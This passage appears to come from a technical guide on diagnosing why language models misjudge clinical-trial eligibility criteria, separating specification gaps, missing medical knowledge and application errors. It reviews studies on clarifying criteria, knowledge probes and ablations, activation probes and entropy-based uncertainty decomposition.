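| It prompts more careful reasoning | Add a request to reason carefully to the old wording |

### When clearer criteria barely help

Rewriting the criteria made little difference in a recent non-clinical test. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä tested models on choosing papers for literature reviews from their titles and abstracts. They rewrote the criteria of seven reviews on which earlier models had often been wrong or had disagreed. They spelled out abbreviations, split long criteria and turned negative statements into positive ones. They also removed criteria that can't be judged from a title and abstract,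 and looked up vague terms in the published reviews.

Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then screened the same 448 papers with both versions. Mean F1 rose only from 0.16 to 0.19. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely answers match labels and is 0 for guessing, fell from 0.12 to 0.11. On average, the models missed 95 of the 107 relevant papers with the original version and 89 with the rewritten one. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the most, from 95 missed papers to 74.

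The rewriting did make models agree more on some criteria. One criterion had required both that a paper be in English and that it discuss prototypes in a certain way. Agreement on the combined criterion was 0.48 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa but more reliable when most answers are the same. After the split, agreement was perfect on whether a paper was in English but only 0.42 on the part about prototypes. The split mainly separated an easy question from one that remained hard, though Huotala and colleagues count it as a success for splitting criteria.

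In another review, removing a negation and spelling out "MVP" as "Minimum Viable Product" raised agreement on one criterion from 0.14 to 0.75, but agreement on a second rewritten criterion fell from 0.74 to 0.13. After the rewriting, the models still found only 9% of that review's relevant papers, up from 1%.

Accuracy depended far more on the review than on the model. In a sample from all 24 reviews in the benchmark, average accuracy ranged from 18% to 99% across reviews but only from 72% to 75% across models. A newer model would therefore probably not have solved the low accuracy on the difficult reviews. Since rewriting the criteria didn't solve it either, Huotala and colleagues suspect that some collections of papers are harder to judge.

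The labels may be part of the problem. In one review, the human reviewers accepted all 23 sampled papers, while the models accepted only 9% before the rewriting and 11% after. Huotala and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may not have based every decision on the title and abstract alone. If the reviewers relied on the full text or an unwritten rule, rewording the published criteria couldn't make the models reproduce their choices.

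The result doesn't show that the original criteria were clear. The people who rewrote them hadn't written the reviews, so they couldn't settle questions that the published text left open. They also followed general rules, whereas the n2c2 researchers adjusted the wording to labelled examples. This may help explain why the n2c2 gains were so much larger, although the models and tasks differed too. Six of the eight models also ran with low reasoning effort and might have benefited more from the new wording at a higher setting.

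### Errors that vague wording hides

A clarification can fix one problem and expose another. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) studied this in another non-clinical task, using 653 questions about pictures from Korean online communities. Many were vague, such as "How do I remove this?" beside a photograph of a ceiling fitting. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to include the missing details, and human annotators checked the rewrites.

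The six models that answered both versions scored 8 to 22 percentage points higher on the rewritten questions. GPT-5 went from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. The number of answers without full marks fell from 3,164 to 2,834.

Some kinds of error nevertheless became more common. Cases in which a model referred to the wrong part of the picture rose from 5.2% of all errors to 16.6%, or from about 165 to 470. Making the question more specific exposed trouble the models already had with the picture, since 87% of the later cases had also been errors with the original question. Those errors had been classified under other headings, mainly as answers that lacked necessary details.

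Errors that Choi and colleagues attributed to missing cultural knowledge also rose, from about 400 to 540. In one case, models took orange bags beside a rural road for safety markers or wasp traps. Korean drivers would recognise them as sandbags for winter snow. Another language model assigned the causes, so the exact numbers depend on its judgement.

Hidden errors like these can also occur in trial screening. A model may classify Patient A's record as unclear because the criterion doesn't specify a date. After the team specifies that any reading counts, the model might miss the old result of 1.9 or compare it with the wrong limit, so the answer is still wrong but for a different reason. An analyst therefore has to examine the errors again after each clarification, because an error that persists doesn't show that the original criterion was clear.

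Clearer questions also don't account for all of the gain in this study. One person had asked whether there were more baby dragons besides the three in a picture. The rewritten question named the game, Genshin Impact, and the quest in which the dragons appear. Anyone who knew the game could have supplied those details, so the rewrite gave the model some of what it would otherwise have had to recognize from the picture.

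Results with web search support this explanation. Search raised GPT-5's score by 7.6 points on the original questions but by only 2.2 on the rewritten ones, which probably already contained some of what a search would find. To separate the effects of clarifications and facts, a researcher has to vary them independently.

### When a model ignores the definition

Rewriting a criterion can help only if the model uses the new wording. Trials often define familiar terms in their own way. In the head and neck cancer trial, a "close margin" normally meant that the surgeon had removed less than 5 millimetres of healthy tissue around the tumour. The trial also counted a margin as close if the first specimen had cancer at its edge, even if further surgery removed plenty of healthy tissue. A model might know the usual meaning and overlook this addition.

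An altered-definition test checks whether the model applies the definition in the prompt or the usual one. The analyst gives a familiar term an unusual meaning and picks a case in which the two meanings lead to different answers. For example, a criterion might require creatinine above the upper limit of normal, which the prompt defines as 3.0 mg/dL for this trial. A man with a reading of 1.9 has high creatinine by ordinary standards but doesn't meet the criterion as defined. If the model answers "met", it has probably used the ordinary limit. A second patient with a reading of 4.0 meets the criterion under either limit, which shows whether the model is answering "not met" to everything.

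In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) ran a non-clinical test of this kind. They wrote 30 short problems in logic and circuit design. Some changed the meaning of a standard symbol or component. Others were ambiguous or contradictory, and a correct answer had to point that out.

Judging by the scores, seven of the problems used altered definitions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each solved six of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved five. One problem redefined "AB" as "A or B", though it normally means "A and B" in logic. Claude followed the new definition, while ChatGPT and Gemini used the ordinary one.

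Four failures in 21 attempts show that models can ignore a stated definition, but the test is too small to estimate how often they do. One more mistake would have lowered a model's score on these problems by 14 percentage points. The reported shares of error types for Claude and ChatGPT also don't add up to 100%, so we can't tell from them how many of the errors came from ignored definitions. ChatGPT did slightly worse on ambiguous circuit terms than on altered definitions, although Thota and colleagues conclude that altered definitions were hardest for all three models.

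Claude's one failure was of a different kind. The prompt gave a circuit component called NAND almost the opposite of its usual behaviour, and Claude rejected the definition as wrong. Thota and colleagues counted this as an error because the task was to follow the prompt. Hospital staff, however, might want a model to question a definition that looks like a typing mistake. A clinical version of the test should therefore use definitions that a real trial could plausibly adopt, and let the model raise a concern about a definition while still following it.

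When a model overrides a definition stated in the prompt, the mistake is an application error, not a specification gap or a knowledge gap. The model's knowledge of the term's ordinary medical meaning may contribute to the mistake. Adding medical facts or repeating the definition may not fix it.

Instead of redefining "the upper limit of normal", the trial team may do better to avoid the term and write "serum creatinine above 3.0 mg/dL". If the model then answers correctly for the man with 1.9, the familiar phrase probably caused the error. If it still answers "met", it may be misreading the result or failing to compare the two numbers.

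## Testing and supplying the medical knowledge

A rewritten criterion can supply medical facts as well as trial decisions, so the model's medical knowledge needs a separate test. A knowledge probe is a question to the model about the medical fact alone. A knowledge ablation adds the fact to the prompt and leaves the criterion unchanged.

### Building a knowledge probe

Suppose a model answers "not met" for Patient B, the woman with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. The analyst first writes down the smallest medical fact that would have changed the answer, which is that 1.2 mg/dL is above the normal range for women. The probe for this fact leaves out the patient's record, because a model that misread her sex could fail even if it knew the fact. It also leaves out the criterion, so that an unclear trial rule can't affect the answer.

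Some models tend to label any statement true, so each true statement needs a false control. A matching pair of statements about men, one true and one false, shows what kind of mistake the model makes.

| Statement about a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL | Correct answer | Model that has only the men's limit | Model that treats 1.2 as high for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is above the usual range for adult women | True | False | True |
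| It is within the usual range for adult women | False | True | False |
| It is above the usual range for adult men | False | False | True |
| It is within the usual range for adult men | True | True | False |

The statements compare a value with the range instead of quoting a limit, because a model that had learned another laboratory's limit might reject a correct limit.

The analyst should ask each question several times, in different wordings, and then allow for lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts in a set and guesses on the rest, its accuracy on true-or-false statements will be

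accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 80% therefore suggests that the model has learned roughly 60% of the facts. This correction works for a set of facts but not for one fact repeated ten times, because a model with a fixed bias toward "true" would give the same answer every time. For a single fact, the analyst can require correct answers to all four statements. A model that guessed at random would pass one time in 16, and a model that always answered "true" would never pass.

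### High probe scores and low task scores

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) used paired probes to test whether models fail at clinical reasoning because they lack medical knowledge. The six models tested, all old by December 2026, were OpenAI o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and the small Llama 3.2 3B. Each item had a short clinical text, called the premise, and a statement. The model had to decide whether the premise entailed the statement, contradicted it or left it open (neutral).

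There were four families of ten items each. The models answered every item ten times, both directly and with step-by-step reasoning. The scores below are averages across models and prompts, calculated from the published results.

| Family | What the model has to judge | Main task | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Whether the results show that a treatment works | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Compositional grounding | Whether the drug, dose and patient fit together | 0.05 | 0.96 |
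| Epistemic verification | Whether the evidence supports a doctor's diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Risk state abstraction | Which event or decision is the most dangerous | 0.09 | 0.86 |

In one item, a woman with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day. The statement is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The true probe describes this dose as contraindicated because her kidney disease greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid, while the false control describes it as acceptable.

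Jullien and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 0.918 on the probes and 0.25 on the main tasks, although the main-task scores in their table average 0.21. On average, a model gave its most common answer to an item 87% of the time, so the errors were mostly not random. The researchers conclude that current models have the relevant knowledge but lack the internal structure to apply it reliably.

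Correcting for guesses lowers the probe score from 0.918 to about 0.84. Most of the shortfall comes from Llama, whose score falls from 0.72 to 0.44, while the other five models average about 0.92 after correction. The main-task score is harder to explain, because choosing at random among three labels would score 0.33. Scores below that level suggest that the models either share a systematic mistake or interpret the labels differently from the answer key.

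### Problems with the labels and prompts

Jullien and colleagues define a premise as contradicting a statement only if the two can't both be true. Their template for causal attribution nevertheless uses "contradiction" for claims that a drug works when the premise has no comparison group. In one example, the premise is that 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the statement is that the drug speeds up healing. It may well do so, but the result doesn't settle the question, so the correct label is "neutral". Jullien and colleagues also treat "neutral" as correct when they discuss this example, so it is unclear how they scored such answers.

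The metformin item has a similar problem. A drug can be dangerous for a patient and still lower her blood sugar, so "neutral" is defensible. A doctor might reply that nobody should expect long-term kidney protection from a contraindicated dose, which would support "contradiction". If the models mostly answered "neutral" in this family, relabelling the items could change their scores from near-total failure to success. The study doesn't report how often the models chose each label, so the size of this effect is unknown.

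Another item lists side effects in a trial: 20 of 70 patients had pain at the injection site and three had a heart attack. The statement to be judged is that injection-site pain carried the highest patient risk. The answer key labels it a "contradiction" because a heart attack does far more harm. But in medical statistics, "risk" often means only how often something happens, and the prompt doesn't specify which meaning applies. An answer based on frequency may therefore reflect a specification gap.

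The prompts also set different standards. The main prompt asks for the relationship between the statement and the premise, without defining the three labels or mentioning medical knowledge. The probe prompt asks whether a statement is correct given the premise and "established medical knowledge". A model could reasonably treat the main task as an exercise in logic and the probe as a medical question.

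The probes were easier in other ways. They had two possible answers instead of three, and they gave both the relevant fact and the conclusion to draw from it. The probe about side effects, for instance, includes the explanation that a heart attack is the greater risk because it could cause serious harm, which makes clear what "risk" means. The probes also kept the premise, so they tested whether a model could approve a finished argument about the case as well as whether it had the fact.

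Llama's results are another reason to doubt the key. It had the lowest probe scores but the highest scores on risk, at 0.25 and 0.27, while o3 scored 0. If the key were wrong or used labels in an unexpected sense, a weak model could outperform stronger ones because its answers are closer to random.

Some of the failures still look real. One premise describes a young woman with fever, pain in her side, painful urination and *E. coli* in her urine, whose doctor blames a pulled muscle. The statement is that she has a urinary tract infection. In some runs, a model accepted the doctor's explanation over the test result, which is wrong under any sensible reading of the labels. The models recognised the infection in the probe, so this is an application error.

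A fairer test would define the labels in both prompts and have clinicians label the items independently. It would also add the medical fact to the main task without stating the conclusion. If models still failed, the evidence that they cannot apply the knowledge would be much stronger. The test would also need more than the current ten items per family.

### Other evidence on applying knowledge

Larger studies also find a difference between recognising medical guidance and following it. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and generated a medical conversation for each. In the detection task, the model had to identify the recommendation applied in the conversation. In the adherence task, the researchers removed the guideline-based response and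 the model had to continue the conversation.

| Model | Detected the recommendation | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 21.8% |

GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B recognised almost the same share of recommendations, but GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many. A recognition test alone would not have revealed this difference. The adherence scores may understate the models' ability because the guidelines come from nine countries or regions and two international organisations, and a reply that differs from one guideline may follow another.

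Other research suggests that models can apply medical rules if they have suitable training or help. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained further on examples applied the rules of three intensive-care scores almost perfectly. These rules are clear and numerical, so the result may not extend to guidelines that require more judgement. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model extract the patient's data and an ordinary program apply the guideline. This improved decisions at a lower cost. Their results also suggest that more reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model follow guidelines.

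Trial matching shows a similar pattern. In tests by Qu and colleagues, models that answered directly were right 62.5% of the time on average. Adding a solver that checked the logic but contained no medical facts raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Writing the problem in a structured form without a solver raised it by only about 3. Some of the wrong direct answers were therefore probably application errors.

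But the solver also made the systems stricter. On the 2021 cases, they rejected 81% of ineligible patients, up from 42%, and accepted 60% of eligible patients, down from 87%. Part of the overall gain may come from correcting the models' tendency to accept too many patients.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

A model can pass a true-or-false probe without being able to produce the fact when a task requires it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured this difference with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They counted a fact as encoded, or stored in the model, if the model could supply it after reading the passage that normally leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer questions about it without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions.

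The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% even with reasoning. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when a model had to produce the answer. For example, a model might be able to identify where the band Oasis played its first concert but not which band first played at that club. Reversed questions were generally no harder when the model could choose from a list.

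Rare facts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones without reasoning. These are encyclopedia facts, and medical facts may behave differently. The definitions also widen the gap between encoded and known facts, because a fact counted as encoded after one success but as known only after success on all four questions.

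Eligibility screening often requires a model to recall medical facts in the less familiar direction. A textbook might explain that doctors give tamoxifen for breast cancers that respond to hormones, but a patient's record might mention only tamoxifen, so the model has to infer the type of cancer from the drug. An analyst who asks "Is tamoxifen used for hormone-sensitive breast cancer?" has already made that connection for the model.

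For Patient B, the analyst can use several probes that reveal progressively less:

| Probe | What the wording gives away |
|---|---|
| "Is 1.2 mg/dL above the usual creatinine range for adult women: true or false?" | That the range for women matters, and a possible answer |
| "What is the usual upper limit of creatinine for adult women?" | That the range for women matters |
| "A woman has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. Is that high?" | Her sex and the result, but not that they are connected |

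A model that passes only the first probe can recognise the fact but may not recall it during screening. An analyst should record this separately as a recall failure, because it is neither a clear knowledge gap nor an ordinary application error. In the models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5% to 20% of those that weren't encoded. More reasoning time may therefore fix a recall failure, but a fact the model never learned usually has to be supplied from an outside source.

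A model that answers an open question correctly may still fail to recall the fact in another prompt. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three small models general-knowledge questions six times each. They classed a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong, and left out the rest. They then asked the known questions again in altered prompts. Between 4% and 24% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and prompt.

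The highest error rates came from prompts containing false answers to other questions. But even an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise", with one worked example, led to errors on 4% to 12% of the known facts. A long medical record changes a prompt far more than that, so a model that recalled a fact easily in a probe may still fail to use it in screening.

Simhi and colleagues also tested whether asking for accuracy would correct the errors. It corrected between 9% and 51% of errors on known facts, but at most 3.2% on unknown ones. If asking for accuracy corrects the decision on Patient B, the model probably already had the fact. If it doesn't, the cause is still unclear, because many errors on known facts also persisted.

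### Looking for a fact inside the model

A model may have stored information that does not appear in its written answers. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small, separate program trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct.

To build a probe for laboratory limits, a researcher would give the model many questions with right and wrong answers and record its activations for each. The simplest probe is a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researcher would then pair the question about women's creatinine with candidate answers, such as 1.1 and 1.3, and compare the probe's scores. The training examples must not include this fact, or the probe could learn the answer itself.

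Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this method to look for hidden knowledge, meaning facts that a model's activations reveal better than its outputs do. They measured knowledge of a fact as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

If 1.1 scored higher than 1.5 and 2.0 but lower than 1.3, K would be 2/3. The researchers calculated K once with scores from an activation probe and again with scores based on the probabilities the model assigns to words. One of these word-based scores was the probability that the model would answer "true" when asked whether a candidate answer was correct.

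They tested three small open models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On average, the activation probes found 40% more knowledge than the best method based on outputs, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probes ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

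Asking a model about Patient B's range many times therefore can't prove that it lacks the fact. An activation probe could provide evidence that the fact is there, but it requires access to the model's internal computations, which companies don't normally give users of closed models. Calderon and colleagues also point out that researchers still disagree about how reliably such methods show that a model has encoded a fact. Finding a hidden fact also doesn't fix the decision, because the model still has to use the fact when it screens the patient.

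### Adding the fact but not changing the criterion

In a knowledge ablation, the analyst supplies the medical fact but leaves open any decision that belongs to the trial. For Patient B, the prompt could include a separate background note: "Laboratories usually set the upper limit of normal creatinine for adult women somewhere between 0.95 and 1.1 mg/dL." The criterion remains "serum creatinine above the upper limit of normal". The note gives a range so that the analyst doesn't choose a limit for the trial.

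Other patients serve as checks. The answer for a man with a creatinine of 1.2 should still be "not met". If it changes, the note may just have made the model more likely to answer "met" in general. Patient A's case should stay unresolved because the note doesn't specify which of his readings counts.

Combining the ablation with an open question about the fact gives four possible results:

| Open question about the fact | Decision with the fact added | Likely explanation |
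|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | A knowledge gap or a recall failure |
| Right | Right | The model had the fact but didn't recall or use it in the original decision |
| Right | Wrong | An application error, an evidence error, a specification gap or a wrong label |
| Wrong | Wrong | Another cause as well as the missing fact, or the model ignored the note |

As with edits to a patient's record, the ablation needs a control, in this case irrelevant text of the same length. Without one, the analyst can't tell whether the note helped only because extra text made the model's answers more careful, or did harm by making the prompt longer. The control should match the real note in position and style but have nothing to do with the decision, such as a sentence about normal eye pressure. A sentence about haemoglobin limits for women would be a poor choice, because it could lead the model to take into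 account that limits can differ by sex.

The effect of the fact is then

accuracy with the relevant note − accuracy with the irrelevant note

Suppose the model judges 80 of 100 patients correctly with no note, 84 with the irrelevant note and 88 with the relevant one. The medical fact then accounts for at most four of the eight extra correct decisions.

### Enriched criteria in trial matching

*Enhancing Clinical Trial Patient Matching through Knowledge Augmentation and Reasoning with Multi-Agent* (Shi, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) is the published study closest to the creatinine example. Its system, MAKAR, keeps the original criterion and adds explanations of its medical terms. Another part of the system then reasons through each condition. The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

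When asked directly, GPT-4o gave the correct creatinine ranges by sex and age. Adding those ranges to the n2c2 criterion still raised its accuracy on creatinine by 8%. A knowledge gap is unlikely to explain this improvement. GPT-4o may have failed to recall the ranges while reading the notes, or the added text may have specified which limits to use, which the short criterion did not.

*Enhancing Clinical Trial Patient Matching through Knowledge Augmentation with Multi-Agents* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lets us estimate which errors disappeared. Among 288 patients, enriching the creatinine criterion reduced errors from about 57 to 33. Wrong "met" answers fell from about 50 to 22, while wrong "not met" answers rose from about 7 to 11. A model that had only the men's limit would wrongly answer "not met" for women like Patient B, so that gap can explain at most about seven of the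 original errors. The model may instead have used limits that were too low, or the annotators may have used higher ones.

The system could search medical databases and the web, but it always chose to write the explanations from the model's own knowledge. Like the self-written guidance in the UT Southwestern studies, these explanations couldn't supply a fact the model had never learned. The earlier version therefore attributes the gains mainly to filling gaps in the criteria. It bases this partly on the system's checks for gaps, which mostly found criteria that were unclear or not detailed enough. This evidence is weak because a model that is confident about a wrong fact won't report a gap.

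Shi and colleagues also separated the effects of the explanations and the reasoning, using ten breast cancer patients and 30 criteria from real trials.

| Version of the system | F1 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.857 |
| Reasoning only | 0.928 |
| Explanations only | 0.933 |
| Both | 0.982 |

Explanations and reasoning helped about equally, but with different cases. One criterion referred to professional guidelines on hormone receptors. With the guideline definitions added, the system judged all ten patients correctly, compared with eight when it used reasoning alone. Another criterion required hormone-sensitive cancer, and one patient's record mentioned only tamoxifen. The version with reasoning connected the drug to hormone-sensitive cancer, but the version with only explanations did not. Explaining a criterion doesn't necessarily supply the knowledge a model needs to interpret the patient's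 record.

Four models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were exactly as accurate with the explanations as without them, while two models with 12 and 14 billion improved slightly. If missing knowledge had been the main problem, the smaller models should have had the most to gain, though they may have been unable to use the extra text. Shi and colleagues caution that they tested only a few models, and they report no control with irrelevant text.

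### Two tests with little or no gain

Adding medical definitions made little difference in a study of French medical examinations. Huang, Bourgeade and Illina (2026), in *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs*, tested whether models could grade students who interview an actor playing a patient. The models judged 179 criteria, such as whether the student had asked how often the patient smoked. In one set of tests, software identified medical terms and added definitions from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary.

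On interviews that included deliberate mistakes, GPT-4o's accuracy with a simple prompt fell from 84.9% to 84.4%, a difference of one criterion. On the other interviews, it rose from 89.9% to 90.5%, also a difference of one criterion. With the same prompt, the accuracy of the other three larger models changed by no more than 2.8 percentage points. Each result came from a single run, so changes this small could be due to chance.

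The researchers suggest that the interviews contained few specialist terms and that most models already understood the common ones. The software also sometimes misidentified terms, which added noise. The definitions therefore had few knowledge gaps to fill, and the result is weak evidence about trials that use rarer terms. If the researchers had first tested what the models knew, they could have measured the effect of the definitions on the criteria that involved unfamiliar facts.

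Help with logic made a bigger difference for some models. Splitting criteria that contained "and" or "or" into separate questions raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the interviews with mistakes from 84.4% to 90.5%, but slightly lowered another model's accuracy. GPT-4o wrote the interviews and the initial labels, which the researchers reviewed without clinicians, so the scores measure agreement with the reviewed labels rather than with medical examiners.

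CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026) describes a much larger test involving cancer trials. Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues screened 3,804 patients over 12 months and published the study in *ESMO Real World Data and Digital Oncology*. Their system combined language models with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the links between them. Its F1 was 0.82, falling to 0.79 without the graph and to 0.78 when the researchers did not divide the work among several models.

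The drop of 0.03 doesn't isolate the effect of medical knowledge, because removing the graph also removed eligibility logic and the check of the models' output against it. The drop is also small compared with the difference between the full system and GPT-4, which reached 0.47 when it answered directly and 0.67 with step-by-step reasoning. CancerNetwork attributes most of the improvement to standardised patient data and fixed eligibility logic, but removing the graph lowered the score only slightly. Other parts of the system may have compensated for the graph's absence.

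Most of the system's remaining errors also seem to have causes other than missing medical knowledge. The researchers attributed 32% to timing, 28% to missing structured data, 18% to ambiguity and negation, and 12% to badly scanned documents. Only the last 10%, in which medical concepts didn't match, clearly resemble a knowledge gap, and some of those mismatches may have come from the graph rather than the language models.

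## Measuring how answers change across clarifications, rewordings and models

Most of the tests so far compare a model's answers with a reference label, which may be wrong or missing. Other methods don't need a label. The analyst varies one source of uncertainty at a time, such as the interpretation of the criterion or the model that applies it, and measures how much the answers change. For example, a criterion may not state which creatinine reading to use. If the answer for Patient A changes from "not met" to "met" when the criterion specifies any reading instead of the latest, that ambiguity affects his case.

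### Entropy

The usual measure of spread is entropy. If a model can answer only "met" or "not met", and answers "met" with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits. A model that answers "met" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. The entropy is 0.29 bits if the model answers "met" either 95% or 5% of the time, and 0 if it always gives the same answer. The formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct, so a model that is consistently wrong gets the same score as one that is consistently right.

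### Splitting the total with clarifications

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses entropy to estimate how much of a model's uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the question. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might specify the United States. The model under test then answers each clarified version several times, and the researchers combine the results.

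Let q(c) be the weight of clarification c, and q(y | c) the probability of answer y under it. The combined probability of an answer is

q(y) = Σ q(c) q(y | c), summed over the clarifications

The total entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y) over all clarifications and answers. Since

−log₂ q(y) = log₂[q(y | c) / q(y)] − log₂ q(y | c)

the average splits into two parts:

total entropy = I(Y; C) + average entropy within each clarification

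Mutual information, I(Y; C), is the average of log₂[q(y | c) / q(y)]. It measures how much the answer depends on which clarification is chosen, and Hou and colleagues treat it as the uncertainty due to ambiguity. The rest of the uncertainty remains even after the question is clarified.

For the creatinine criterion, suppose there are two equally likely clarifications, "latest reading" and "any reading". The table shows three possible results.

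| Probability of "met": latest reading, any reading | Total entropy | Due to ambiguity | Left after clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.95 | 1 bit | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05, 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 0 | 0.29 |

A model that handles Patient A well would produce the top row. Overall it answers "met" half the time, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, but its answer is nearly certain under either clarification. In the middle row the total is the same, but the clarifications don't change how often the model answers "met", so none of the uncertainty comes from the choice of reading.

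The bottom row could come from Patient B, the woman whose only reading is 1.2, if the model has only the men's limit. Both clarifications should lead to "met", but the model almost always answers "not met". Its answers have low entropy and don't change with clarification, so the method gives almost no sign of the error. This is a serious weakness for finding knowledge gaps, because models often repeat the same mistake, as they did in the clinical inference tests by Jullien and colleagues.

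The result also depends on the weights. If "latest reading" had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the top row's ambiguity would fall from 0.71 bits to 0.30, even with the same criterion and the same model answers to each version. Very small values may be due to chance. A model that answers "met" four times in ten under one clarification and six times in ten under the other gets an ambiguity score of 0.03 bits, but two sets of ten fair coin flips often differ by that much.

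### How well the ambiguity score works

Hou and colleagues tested the method on general questions, running GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, ten times per input. They measured success with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries labelled as ambiguous or clear, total entropy alone, without clarifications, scored 0.549. The method scored 0.717 with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 0.898 with the dataset's own, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the possible readings, which are often subtle in AmbigQA. On a set of instructions that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, the method scored 0.813 with model-written clarifications and 0.967 with the correct ones.

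A model asked to list the possible interpretations of a trial criterion may miss some, which is a reason to collect them from people who have screened patients, including any experts who disagreed about the label. For "serum creatinine above the upper limit of normal", a model might list different laboratories' limits but omit the date of the test.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid clarification to lead to exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. Two clarifications are equivalent if they lead to the same answer. For Patient A, "latest reading" meets both requirements, but "urine creatinine" does not, because it changes the question. For Patient B, "latest reading" and "any reading" are equivalent because she has only one reading.

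The equivalence rule suits open questions better than eligibility criteria, which have so few possible answers that many interpretations lead to the same one. "Any reading" and "the highest reading in the past three years" both give "met" for Patient A but could give different answers for other patients. An analyst should therefore measure ambiguity over a range of patients before concluding that two interpretations of a criterion are interchangeable.

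### What remains after clarifying

Hou and colleagues suggest treating the entropy left after clarification as a measure of missing knowledge, on the assumption that ambiguity is the only source of uncertainty that better knowledge couldn't remove. They acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition, and they concentrate on the uncertainty that comes from ambiguity.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) shows why the assumption matters. Even a perfect model can remain uncertain after a question is clarified, because the outcome may still be partly random. For example, Patient C's record contains no creatinine reading, so a model forced to choose between "met" and "not met" might give each answer half the time under any clarification. The formula would then leave one bit of uncertainty that more medical knowledge could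 not remove.

Their solution is to vary the model as well as the clarification. The total then has three parts:

total entropy = spread across clarifications within each model + disagreement between models + average entropy left

Suppose two models screen the woman from an earlier example, whose creatinine was 1.2 two years ago and 0.9 last month. One model has learned the creatinine limit for women, and the other has learned only the limit for men.

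| Model | "Met" under "latest reading" | "Met" under "any reading" |
|---|---|---|
| Has the women's limit | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Has only the men's limit | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With equal weights, the total is about 0.85 bits. The clarifications account for 0.36, disagreement between the models for 0.21, and the small variation within each model and clarification for the remaining 0.29 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

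The two main causes affect each other here, because the choice of reading affects only the answers of the model that has the women's limit. If the other model learned that limit, the disagreement would fall to zero and the ambiguity would rise to 0.71 bits, even though the criterion was the same. If both models lacked the limit, disagreement and ambiguity would both be zero.

Tang and colleagues describe the same effect in general questions. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film, but a model with knowledge of only one film can give only one answer. In their tests, larger models tended to find more of the valid answers, though even the strongest found far fewer than existed. A low ambiguity score can therefore mean that the criterion is clear or that the model lacks the knowledge needed to find a second reading.

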